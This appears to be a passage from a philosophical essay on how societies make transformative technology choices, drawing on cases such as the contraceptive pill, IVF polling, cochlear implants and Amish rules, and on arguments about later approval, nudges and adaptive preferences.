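Nobody in the voter example decided that the technology should spread, and most voters were against it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on big decisions preceded Paul's, distinguished three ways of entering a new life. People *opt* when they face a momentous change and take it up as their own. They *convert* when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and they *drift* when inertia or circumstance carries them along. The terms describe only how people enter a new life, not how well it turns out. *The Illusion of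 Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies them to both persons and groups.

Societies probably adopt most technologies without making a collective choice. Ji describes a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, then finds a few years later that AI has automated the simpler programming tasks and made junior jobs harder to get. None of the students who choose this degree decides what AI does to the profession.

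Drift can lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen. Suppose 100 people can each gain 2 units of utility by using a technology, whatever the others do, but each user lowers every other person's utility by 0.05. Anyone who considers only their own utility will use it. If all 100 do, each person gains 2 and loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, so everyone is 2.95 worse off by the values they started with. If people later stop caring about what they lost, they will notice only the gain.

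A legislature could prevent this, and under List's definition it could count as an agent that chooses. According to Blackford, it might forbid, hinder, permit or fund the research that radical enhancement requires. Leaving the matter to the market is also a choice if the legislature knows what is at stake, but it may not know. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the disagreement over whether artificial general intelligence would transform society at all, and point out that people have to answer that question before they can ask whether the transformation would be good or bad. Legislators who expect little to change will not see themselves as facing a transformative choice.

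Companies may make a transformative choice where governments do not. Paul discussed social media in a 2021 podcast. The show notes, the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), list as a main point that technology does more than nudge people; it changes who they are and what they want, "individually and collectively". A company that claims to give users what they want has a poor defence if its product created the want. The notes also raise a problem about consent, since people may have little basis for deciding whether to use something that will alter the preferences on which they would base the decision.

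The worry that a technology will change our values is serious, but it covers changes of very different sizes. Someone who now wants to check their phone every ten minutes has acquired a new preference. If the habit annoys them, they still hold enough of their old values to disapprove of it. The worry is greatest for people who no longer see anything wrong with the habit.

### What large numbers make easier

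In some respects a society is better placed than a person to make a transformative choice. Suppose each person has a 0.6 chance of being glad to have a technology, independently of everyone else. Someone deciding for themselves can't be sure they will be glad, but a government deciding for a million people can be almost certain that between 59.8 and 60.2 per cent of them will be. Sarah Moss's argument about childbirth is also much weaker here, because a government mostly needs to know how big the groups are, while an expectant mother needs to know which group of women she belongs to.

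But this works only if people's reactions are independent. Suppose instead there is a 0.6 chance that the technology will suit nearly everyone and a 0.4 chance that it will suit hardly anyone. The government then faces the same gamble as a single person, but with a million people's lives at stake. Technologies that change how people deal with one another are probably closer to this case. *How Technologies Divide Us*, Tech Policy Press' interview with the writer Nicholas Carr, makes the point that a new communication system, once widely used, changes how people form relationships and see the world, as well as speeding up their messages. A thousand people with telephones in a country of fifty million could have told their government very little about life in a country where everyone had one.

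Blackford notes that some societies can watch others adopt a technology first. The technology may have changed the values of the citizens who adopted it, so their approval has the same weakness as the vampire friends' approval. But the observers still have the earlier values, and they can look at how the other country's citizens live as well as what they say about it, though they may misread what they see. If people there are lonelier, or have stopped looking after their parents, the observers can count that as a loss even if nobody in the other country does.

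### When nobody has gone first

*The transformative potential of decisions* suggests that individuals facing choices such as emigration or divorce may cope by drawing on their social and cultural environment. A society can learn from others that have already adopted a technology, unless it is the first to do so. If a technology spreads across the world at once, no country can watch another adopt it first, and humanity as a whole has no outside society to consult.

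Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would be transformative and nobody has yet been through it. People who train as doctors or become parents have usually watched others do so, and though they may misunderstand what they saw, they have some idea which of their values will have to give way. In Callard's terms, they can aspire to the new life. The first person to accept a radical enhancement would be more like a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", but without the reasonable safety that travellers can usually expect today. Blackford thinks entire societies are even less likely than individuals to have role models or a manual.

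Societies also tend to learn about a technology after the best time to act. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) observes that people have great power to steer a technology while it is still speculative, when they also know least about what it will do.

People who refuse a technology may not be able to keep the life they wanted to protect. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* describes a student whose teacher marks work with the help of ChatGPT and whose classmates take out their phones for a quiz and leave them out, and a churchgoer listening to a polished sermon that somehow falls flat. AI can change what school or worship is like for them even if they don't use it themselves.

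The refusers' values may change as well. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model in which people's values shift through random exploration, feedback from their surroundings, their personal AI assistants and the pull of their neighbours. The neighbours' part of the model has the form

new value = old value + *w* × (neighbours' average − old value),

where *w* is the strength of the pull. Take someone who refuses a technology and whose attitude to it is 0, surrounded by adopters whose attitude stays at 1. If *w* is 0.1 and nothing else affects them, their attitude will be 0.1 after one round and about 0.65 after ten. They will have moved most of the way to accepting the technology without ever having used it.

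The outcome depends on the assumption that people keep yielding to their neighbours. In an older model by Friedkin and Johnsen, which Tomašev and colleagues also describe, everyone keeps giving some weight to their first opinion. A refuser who gave that opinion a weight of 0.4 and the neighbours a weight of 0.6 would settle at 0.6. In other models, people listen only to those who already think much as they do, and the population splits into camps. Religious communities that live apart from their neighbours suggest that such a split is realistic, though living that way takes a good deal of organisation. For most people, refusing a technology that their society has adopted will also be transformative.

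### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A newcomer to durian can at least list the possible results, from delicious to disgusting, but a society adopting a new technology may overlook the result that matters most because nobody has thought of it. In *Real World Problems* (2018), Paul and the economist John Quiggin examine how people ought to deliberate from their own point of view when they have an incomplete grasp of the facts and a limited ability to reason. According to *Epistemically feasible choice*, the University of Queensland's description of a research project the two worked on together, individuals and policy-makers alike have to decide without being fully aware of all the relevant possibilities. The project's examples range from marriage to environmental policy and the funding of science.

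An expected utility calculation can be arithmetically correct and still leave out an outcome, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the omission. Suppose a society values its present way of life at 4. It thinks a technology has a 0.7 chance of producing a result worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of producing one worth −5. The expected utility of adopting it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is more than 4, so the society adopts it. If there was also a 0.1 chance of a disaster worth −50 that nobody had considered, the other two probabilities should have been 0.63 and 0.27, and the expected utility was 6.3 − 1.35 − 5 = −0.05. If the 0.1 chance was instead of an unforeseen benefit worth 50, the expected utility was 9.95.

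Crooked Timber's *A snippet on bounded rationality* (2018) attributes financial crises partly to such gaps. Investors optimise carefully using an incomplete model of the world, and then many of them quickly become aware of something they had disregarded, such as many borrowers defaulting at once. Investors can usually agree afterwards that they have lost money, but a society that overlooked a change in its own values might not agree that anything had gone wrong.

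One response is to judge situations as a whole instead of trying to list every outcome. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers a decision-maker who can follow the branches of a decision only so far. Where the analysis stops, they assign a number to the whole situation, much as a chess program scores a position without playing out the game. The paper suggests that this approach may help justify the precautionary principle, the controversial idea that people should guard against serious harms before they have proof of them. A society might give a low score to any position it could not retreat from, whatever might follow. The comparison with chess is limited, however. A program can learn which positions are promising because the goal of the game stays the same, but a transformative technology may change a society's goals.

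### Openness to change and Blackford's case for small steps

Blackford thinks societies have little choice but to decide by their present values. Some transhumanists appeal to a cosmic purpose that humanity should serve, but Blackford doubts that any purpose could bind people regardless of what they care about. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, asks people to judge it by distinctively human values. Blackford replies that these values vary a good deal and needn't include remaining as we are, since it may be part of human nature to be dissatisfied with human limits.

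Blackford's main example is treatments that greatly slow ageing. These have considerable appeal by present values, since people are near the peak of their powers for only a couple of decades. Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring, and Agar expects people who do not age to become terrified of accidents. Blackford finds both predictions speculative, but accepts that a society of such people would develop different values, in ways that nobody can foresee.

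This objection would be decisive if people wanted their values never to change, but most do not. Children generally want to become adults, even if they sense that adults care about different things. Liberal democracies have long been open to new ideas and even to revolutions in values. Blackford concludes that present values already allow for some change in values, which is how people and societies make transformative choices as often as they do.

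This kind of openness partly answers the question of whose values to use, because a society that welcomes change does not betray its present values by changing. But openness does not determine which changes a society should welcome. Someone can be open to new ideas and still hope never to become cruel. As Blackford acknowledges, not everyone is open to change, so a policy that suits a majority who want change may impose a transformation on people who never wanted one.

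Blackford also points out that if our ancestors had foreseen some of the changes we now value, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented them. This may well be true, but we judge those changes to be improvements by the values we hold now. A society that had grown more warlike could judge its own changes to be improvements in the same way.

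With radical enhancement, Blackford worries less about society being transformed, which happens often, than about how far and how fast the change might go. The risks are so hard to specify that the only general advice is to "minimize the awfulness" of the worst that might happen, as judged by present values. This advice resembles the maximin rule and faces Paul's objection that such rules still require utilities. Blackford does name one danger, which is that enhanced and unenhanced people might lose their spontaneous sympathy for one another. Cooperation could then break down, and there might be civil strife.

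Blackford therefore wants any path to radical enhancement to go through moderate enhancement, which would bring people to about the level of today's most gifted or longest-lived. Society would pause repeatedly to take stock and decide what to do next. No single generation could finish the work, which Blackford compares to building a medieval cathedral. Going slowly would supply some of the missing witnesses, because people who had taken the first step could describe it to those considering the second. By the fifth step, though, the people taking stock would have values that the first four steps had helped form, and they might approve of a result that the original population would have refused.

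## How technologies have changed the standards by which they were judged

People now judge older technologies by values that those technologies may have helped to form, so something like Blackford's fifth step has already happened. Philosophers call a change in moral values or norms that a technology brings about *technomoral change*. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, finds an early worry about it in Plato, whose Socrates complains that the alphabet will ruin people's memories and give the masses knowledge fit only for natural rulers. Most people who can read would now count giving the masses knowledge in the alphabet's favour.

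People can reverse an opinion without changing their values. Swierstra remembers when it was good manners to offer guests a cigarette. Hosts stopped because people learned from X-rays and computer statistics that smoking is harmful. Hosts presumably care about their guests as much as they ever did, and only their beliefs about the consequences of smoking changed. Opinion can also seem to reverse because a later survey sampled different people or asked a different question. Anyone who claims that a technology changed a society's values has to rule out both explanations.

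### How a problem can produce a value

Van de Poel and Kudina take their account of value change largely from the American philosopher John Dewey. It begins with what Dewey called an *indeterminate* situation, one that feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. People react to it at once, but they also bring values that worked in earlier situations, which they treat as hypotheses. If the reaction and the values conflict, people look for a way of acting that removes the unease, and in doing so they may reinterpret an old value or arrive at a new one. On this view, a technology changes values mainly by putting people in situations where their existing values do not work well.

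In 2013, Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, changed how people understood privacy, one of the standards by which it was judged. Google understood privacy as control over one's own data, and promised this to wearers. That did not protect the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer in a restaurant or a locker room was filming. They began to talk about privacy in other ways, for instance as being left alone by strangers in public. Van de Poel and Kudina call it *value dynamism* when people reinterpret a value for one situation, and *value adaptation* when the new interpretation carries over to others. Their example of adaptation is the "right to be forgotten". People thought it was a virtue of the early internet that it kept everything, until a teacher could lose a job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles in it. In 2014 Europeans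 gained a legal right to have some such material removed.

In *value emergence*, existing values are of little use and people develop a new one. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of sustainability. The word dates from 1713, when Germans were concerned about their forests, but the value became prominent worldwide only after a United Nations report in 1987. In a summary of their account for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van de Poel describes a more recent example, explainability, as a response to opaque machine learning systems. The boundaries between kinds of value change are not sharp. The right to be forgotten, for example, may be less new than it looks, since Britain had let some offenders put old convictions behind them since 1974.

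If this account is right, later values are answers to problems that the earlier population had not met. People may have good reasons for these values, which are then not just effects of the technology. A society that has adopted a technology therefore looks more like someone who has learned from experience than like one of Paul's vampires.

But the account works best when somebody notices that something is wrong. Van de Poel and Kudina themselves mention glass office doors, which lead employees to expect transparency and value privacy less. If the employees feel no unease, they have no reason to inquire, and the value fades without anyone deciding that it should. Similarly, the person who stops caring about quiet streets after ten years of driving has not solved a problem. The account therefore explains how technologies add values better than how they weaken them.

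*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) sorts the ways technologies change moral standards by whether a technology affects how people make moral decisions, relate to one another or perceive situations. Swierstra adds that many norms depend on a penalty, and that a technology can remove it. The contraceptive pill, for example, let women have sex without risking an unwanted pregnancy, which had been one of the main penalties behind the old sexual morality.

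### The pill, and values that were already moving

The pill is the standard example of technomoral change, but van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, shows that its effect is hard to determine. When the pill reached the Netherlands in about 1963, the public norm was still conservative, but many people's private values had already begun to shift, probably as part of a longer generational change. Condoms had also existed for centuries without starting a sexual revolution.

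A public norm can persist after people stop holding the values behind it. Suppose that each of 100 villagers privately sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage but believes that the other 99 disapprove, so they all stay silent and follow the norm against it or pretend to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls this *pluralistic ignorance*. If a new technology lets a few villagers break the norm openly without suffering much for it, the rest may discover that their neighbors never disapproved either. An observer would then mistake the change in public behavior for a change in the villagers' values.

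Van de Poel still thinks the pill contributed. Women could take it for medical reasons and well before having sex, which made it less of a taboo than the condom, and by 1976 about 40 per cent of Dutch women were using it. The clearest sign of a new standard is that the abortion rate hardly changed, although doctors had expected such a reliable contraceptive to reduce it. Van de Poel reports the explanation that people had come to regard having children as something to plan, so although there were fewer accidental pregnancies, people were less willing to accept those that happened. Here the technology does seem to have changed what people counted as a problem.

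### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a procedure in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. People often describe the public's response as horror followed by acceptance, and some evidence supports this. A Harris poll in 1969 found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, reports on a Gallup poll taken between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. In that poll, 60 per cent of Americans favoured IVF and 28 per cent opposed it, and 53 per cent said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

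*Happy Birthday Louise*, from the advocacy group the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that the public's first reaction to IVF was fascination and approval. It therefore disputes the change of heart over IVF often cited by commentators who expect people to get used to cloning or "designer babies." The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* similarly concludes that hostile newspapers and anti-abortion groups did not represent public opinion.

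The two polls cannot settle the matter because their questions differed. Someone might believe that IVF defies God's will and still not want to stop a childless couple from using it. Gallup also built a reason into each answer. People could oppose IVF because it was "not natural" or favour it because it would give couples a child they could not otherwise have, and the second reason is hard to reject. Hardly anyone had experience of living with IVF by August 1978, so such experience does not explain any change in opinion since 1969.

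The birth of a healthy baby may well have changed public opinion of IVF. Doctors had seriously debated whether IVF could produce a normal child, and 93 per cent of Gallup's respondents had heard about the baby. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the US health department, includes LeRoy Walters's ranking of twelve ethical issues by how often writers on clinical IVF research had raised them. Risk to the future child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and the naturalness of the procedure only ninth.

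Later evidence has weakened some of these objections more than others. How often IVF harms children is mostly a question of fact, and by 2003 more than a million IVF births had provided evidence about it. The theologian Paul Ramsey, in testimony to the same board that was republished in summary as *On In Vitro Fertilization* (Ramsey, 2021), rejected IVF with the words "not now, not ever". One of his reasons was the "irremovable possibility" of a damaged child, and another was that the procedure was an assault on marriage. Healthy births weaken the first reason, although they can never bring the risk to zero, but they have no bearing on the second.

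Wide acceptance of IVF has not settled what an embryo is. In a Gallup survey of May 2024, reported by Beliefnet, 82 per cent of American adults called IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong. But only 49 per cent thought it acceptable to destroy the frozen embryos left over, while 43 per cent thought it wrong, according to The Baptist Record's *Americans OK with IVF, divided over embryo destruction*. That February the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled that frozen embryos are human beings. The state's legislature then passed a law to protect IVF patients and clinics from liability, according to Baptist News Global. The 82 per cent is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent who favoured IVF 46 years earlier, because people can favour a procedure without finding it morally acceptable, or the reverse. *IVF acceptable only because public isn't aware of human price tag*, from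 the British anti-abortion group SPUC, also notes that Gallup had not previously included IVF in this survey.

Australia has better evidence, because pollsters there asked the same question about married couples 14 times between 1981 and 2001. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) collects the results, along with answers to some questions asked less regularly.

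| Percentage of Australians approving | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77 (1981) | 86 (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45 (1982) | 65 (1993) |
| Surrogacy using IVF | 32 (1982) | 30 if commercial, 53 if altruistic (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18 (1993) | 38 (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7 (1993) | 31 (2000) |

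Approval of IVF for married couples was high from the start. It dipped in the second year, perhaps because of bad publicity about discarded embryos, and later rose. Approval of embryo donation rose by 20 points as the share of undecided people fell from 25 to 5 per cent, while disapproval was 30 per cent in both polls. As far as the totals show, the new approvers had been undecided rather than opposed. Familiarity did not make every practice acceptable, since commercial surrogacy was no more popular in 1993 than surrogacy in general had been in 1982.

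The increase in support for single and lesbian women using donor sperm is the best candidate for a change in values. Nobody learned much about the medical effects of donor sperm between 1993 and 2000, so new beliefs about safety can hardly explain the increase. Instead, some Australians seem to have changed their minds about who should be able to have a child. Reproductive technology may have contributed to this change, partly by giving people new ways to argue. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* uses the example of "reproductive autonomy", a concept whose moral implications became clear as new medical technologies arrived. But attitudes towards gay people and single mothers were also changing for many other reasons, and the polls cannot separate these influences.

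Government policy on IVF also differed from public opinion. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reports that the US government stopped making new grants for IVF research in August 1975 because of moral qualms. Under the health department's rules, funding could not resume until the Ethics Advisory Board had given its advice. So in the summer of 1978 the government was withholding support from a procedure that most of the public favoured. Comparing the government's position in 1978 with a poll from 2024 would suggest a great moral change, but much of it would come from switching from officials to the public.

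IVF may have changed standards more deeply by making further choices possible. Doctors can now test an IVF embryo for some inherited conditions before placing it in the womb. Swierstra argues that parents once had to accept a child's severe disability as fate, and that some found meaning in doing so. Once a test exists, declining it is a choice, and other people may ask the parents to justify it. Swierstra cites only "some signs" of growing pressure on women to take such tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gallup did not ask people in its 1978 survey whether they approved of this change, and the parents who now feel the pressure may never have had an opinion about IVF itself.

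### Cochlear implants and Deaf communities

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the inner ear and stimulates the hearing nerve directly. American regulators approved one for children aged two and over in 1990. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, the main organisation of deaf people in the United States, condemned the decision as unsound on scientific, procedural and ethical grounds. It complained that the long-term benefits for young children were unproven, and that the regulators had not properly consulted deaf people. But in 2000 the association published a new statement that treated implants as one option among several and recognised parents' right to make an informed choice. The association still rejected the idea that deaf people need fixing, and urged families to give deaf children sign language whether or not they had an implant.

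This looks more like a change in beliefs and circumstances than a change in values. By 2000 there was a decade of evidence about children with implants, and the association wanted to represent some of those children and their parents. Both statements include what it cared about most, that deaf people can live full lives and that sign language is central to many of them.

The decision also rested with parents, not the association. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom have never been part of a Deaf community. According to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, surgeons in the United States had implanted about 65,000 devices in children and about 118,000 in adults by December 2019. These figures count devices, not people, and do not give the share of deaf children who have one. The figure for children reflects what parents wanted,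 and neither figure is evidence that Deaf adults changed their minds.

Some Deaf people and their supporters object that cochlear implants shrink the community whose values would count against them. Suppose that 60 deaf children live near a signing school that needs 40 pupils to stay open, and that children with implants go to ordinary schools. If 20 families choose an implant, the school can stay open. If one more does, it closes, even for the 39 children whose families declined. No family chose to close the school, and each may have done what was best for its own child.

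The loss of a Deaf community would affect values as well as services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Barnes's point that people form their idea of themselves from the ideas their society makes available. Society readily offers disabled people the idea of a "brave inspiration" but not that of a "thriving person in an unconventional body." A Deaf community is one of the few places where a deaf child can learn something like the latter. If the community dwindles, later deaf people may be more enthusiastic about implants partly because fewer of them have met anyone who lives well without one.

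This objection explains why later approval would be weak evidence, but it gives a particular family a less convincing reason to refuse the implant. Parents can reasonably reply that their child has no duty to keep a community alive. The choice is also less stark than the example suggests, because a child with an implant is still deaf when the device is off, and can learn to sign and join the community later. The extent of the loss therefore depends on schools and families as well as on the implant.

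### Amish communities

The Amish, a Christian group who live mainly in North America, judge a technology by what it will do to their community, a standard that most societies barely use. *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), by the sociologist Donald Kraybill, describes how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, do this. Each church district has an unwritten set of rules, the *Ordnung*, which its members review twice a year. The leaders may say nothing about a new device until its effects are clearer, and then accept, restrict or forbid it.

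A few Lancaster families had telephones in the early 1900s, and the church banned them from homes in about 1910. The leaders disliked the gossip and the connection to the outside world, and thought that people should visit one another. But a telephone was useful for calling a doctor, and from the 1930s the church began to let groups of families share one in a small outdoor shed. The church made a similar distinction with cars. Members may not own one, because a car would let them live and work far apart, but they may ride in one that a neighbour drives.

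The Amish compromise over milk shows how fine the distinctions can be. In the late 1960s, dairies told farmers to keep their milk in refrigerated tanks, which normally ran on mains electricity. Many families would have lost their farms if they had refused. The bishops accepted the tanks, provided that the farmers cooled them with diesel engines and stirred the milk with battery power, but would not allow collection on Sundays. Jameson Wetmore, in *Amish Technology* (2007), argues that such rules protect the community by keeping out devices that would divide people and by making the Amish visibly different from their neighbours, which reminds them of who they are.

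In these cases the rules changed while the values behind them apparently stayed much the same. The Amish had learned more about what a telephone does, and they found a way to call a doctor without encouraging gossip. They seem to have avoided the problem in van de Poel and Kudina's glass-door example because they deliberately look for losses instead of waiting to feel uneasy.

Yet Amish values may not be as fixed as this suggests. As land became scarce, many Lancaster Amish left farming for small businesses, which gave them stronger reasons to want telephones and power tools. When one generation reluctantly accepts a compromise, the next grows up with it and judges new requests against it. Agreement within a community also reflects who has stayed. People join the Amish church as adults, and perhaps one in seven children of Amish parents does not join. Those who most wanted a car or a computer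 are likely to be among them, and they have no say when the community next reviews its rules.

### The missing comparison

Amish communities are about the nearest thing to a society that refused cars and mains electricity, but they ride in their neighbours' cars, use modern hospitals and sell furniture to customers who order it by telephone. Their experience is good evidence that a group can live contentedly while refusing some technologies that everybody around it has accepted, but much weaker evidence about what the United States would have been like if everybody had refused them.

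The figures for IVF have the same gap. According to Kovacs and colleagues, average approval of IVF for married couples was 74.8 per cent in the Australian polls from 1982 to 1997 and 85.6 per cent in those of 2000 and 2001. To find out how much of this 10.8-point increase came from living with IVF, someone would need to poll an Australia that had banned it in 1981 but was otherwise the same. Approval there might have risen by 8 points anyway as Australians became more liberal, or it might have fallen because nobody would have had a niece or a colleague born through IVF.

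The choice of cases also introduces a bias. People study the pill and IVF because these technologies lasted, and a technology that lasts usually has many satisfied users. Societies also drop technologies, and people who regret them or never took to them leave less of a record. A list of famous cases therefore tends to suggest that people always come to approve of a new technology. If Australians had refused IVF in 1981, their grandchildren might have been just as content with that decision, but nobody can find that out by polling the Australians who accepted it.

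## Why later approval does not settle the matter

Most Australians approve of IVF, but that does not settle whether Australia was right to adopt it. People could defend almost any technology that lasts by saying that those who have lived with it are glad to have it, so its opponents must have been wrong.

People often choose something because they expect to be glad they did, and Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when they should. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should, which seems sensible. But suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby. She knows she would love the child and never wish him away, so she too would be glad she did it. Hardly anyone thinks this is a good reason for her to conceive now.

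Later gladness is sometimes a mistake, as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible choices, but the young mother's gladness is not. She may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that has her son in it. Harman argues that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and the girl does not yet love this child before she conceives him.

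If someone knows they will reasonably believe something tomorrow, on evidence at least as good as today's, they arguably ought to believe it now, because beliefs always aim at the truth. Harman denies that people should likewise adopt now the preferences they know they will reasonably have later, since a person can form new attachments without learning anything that bears on the earlier choice.

If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad she had that child instead. The same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. She can't solve the problem by asking which choice would make her gladder. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad, and if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent.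 She still ought not to have the child. Similarly, the users of a technology might be more enthusiastic about it than a society that refused it would be about refusing, even if refusing was wiser.

Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence, because people are usually glad about a choice when it was the better one. It becomes poor evidence when someone knows it will come from attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person they would have been had they chosen differently. Both can affect how people judge a technology. A father whose daughter was conceived by IVF has a reason to be glad about IVF that nobody had before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and someone who grew up with the internet may find it hard to identify with the person they would have been without it.

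### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for government use of *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthier dishes first on a menu. Under their *as-judged-by-themselves test*, a nudge is acceptable if the people affected would judge themselves better off for it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) takes this to mean the judgment people would make afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought, so an opinion poll is only a rough guide to whether a policy passes.

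The test works well when people's aims stay the same. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages. Luke is very glad to get them, and he judges them by a standard he already held.

In Pettigrew's case of *Happy Parent*, a person values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. After adopting a child, they would value a child-free life at 4 and parenthood at 128. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would be delighted afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. But the government would have pushed them towards something they did not want, knowing that this would change what they wanted.

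In *Deborah's pregnancy*, which Pettigrew adapts from Harman, someone else bears the harm. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But once she has a child, she will love that child and will not wish she had had a different one. The test would therefore allow a government to nudge her into conceiving immediately.

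### Asking people before and after

The obvious fix is to require people's approval both before and after. This would rule out both nudges, since the future parent and Deborah would each object beforehand. A society could similarly require majority support for a technology both before and after its adoption.

Pettigrew argues that this is still not enough, using a case he calls *Unhappy Parent*.

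| | Value of child-free life | Value of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting a child | 8 | 12 |
| After staying child-free | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood to staying child-free both before adopting (128 to 120) and after (12 to 8), so they would approve of the nudge at both times. But they would end up with a life they value at only 12, when they could have stayed child-free and had a life they valued at 120, with slight regret about not being a parent. Pettigrew thinks they should stay child-free, and that seems right.

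If so, the case also answers a question Harman left open, which is whether people should always do what they would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. The unhappy parent would be glad to have adopted and would regret not adopting, but should not adopt.

Asking people whether they prefer life with or without a technology can fail to reveal that both have become worse. Suppose that after twenty years with one, people find their work and friendships much less rewarding than before, but would find life without the technology even worse. Nearly all of them would vote to keep it. To discover the decline, a pollster would also have to ask how good their lives were.

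All this assumes that the parent's 12 and the child-free person's 120 are on the same scale. If the parent has become visibly miserable, it is hard to doubt that they are worse off. Comparing two generations with different ideas of a good life is harder.

Requiring approval beforehand can also be too strict, because a society with this rule would have to reject any technology that most of its members opposed out of prejudice or ignorance. Pettigrew keeps the idea of seeking approval both before and after adoption, but applies the test to his weighted average of a person's utilities over time.

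### When people would be content either way

Sunstein accepts that the test has trouble when a nudge creates the preference people use to judge it. In one of his examples, a woman is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If she had been enrolled in an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one and stayed in it. Both plans pass the test, so it can't determine which should be the default.

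*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same problem with transformative experiences. People might be happy with their choice either way, which makes the test of later approval indeterminate. The test can still rule out options that people would dislike afterwards. But it doesn't help a society decide whether to adopt a technology if the society would be equally content either way.

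Paul and Sunstein think a government might decide such cases on welfare, by asking which choice makes people's lives go better. That may not be the choice people would endorse. They acknowledge serious questions about *incommensurability*, meaning that there may be no common scale for comparing the two lives. If a technology prevents many childhood deaths and does little else, the comparison is easy. But if it makes people healthier and less attached to their families, someone has to decide how much family attachment is worth, and people might answer differently before and after adopting the technology. Welfare therefore seems less likely to settle a case the more the technology changes people's values.

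### Learning, adapting and being made to approve

The weight later approval deserves depends on what caused it. People may have learned something by living with the technology, or they may have adapted to a situation they could not change. Something may also have made them approve regardless of what they had learned or what alternatives they had.

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone forms it by adjusting their wants to the options they have. The standard example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to question utilitarianism, understood as the view that society should satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox if he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.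 Similarly, someone who cannot find a car-free street may stop wanting to live on one.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes adaptation to much worse conditions in *Women and Human Development*. She talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were far more discontented and protested to the local government for clean water and electricity. They were also happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. The programme might have looked like a failure in a survey that measured only contentment.

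Opponents of such programmes ask whether they amount to brainwashing. Nussbaum answers that tradition and intimidation can shape existing preferences too, so leaving those preferences alone is not neutral. Similarly, people who see no need for a new technology may have adapted to living without it, so their opposition beforehand deserves as much scrutiny as their approval afterwards.

It is easy to accuse other people of adapting. Elizabeth Barnes criticises the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are like the fox with the grapes. In a passage that Marsh (2019) quotes in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, she accepts that most people think it common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, but points out that most people in the 1950s thought the same about being gay. Harman believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear,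 though she admits that this is controversial. Yet she thinks deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody cured them, because deafness has shaped who they are. She objects to using their gladness as a reason not to cure a baby, whose character deafness has not yet shaped.

Someone can also question a preference without calling it irrational. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide only to what others owe them. Nussbaum tells of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She did not protest, because she knew nothing would change. She may have been sensible not to waste energy on anger, but her employer still owed her fair pay. Similarly, people who no longer mind surveillance technology may still have a right to privacy.

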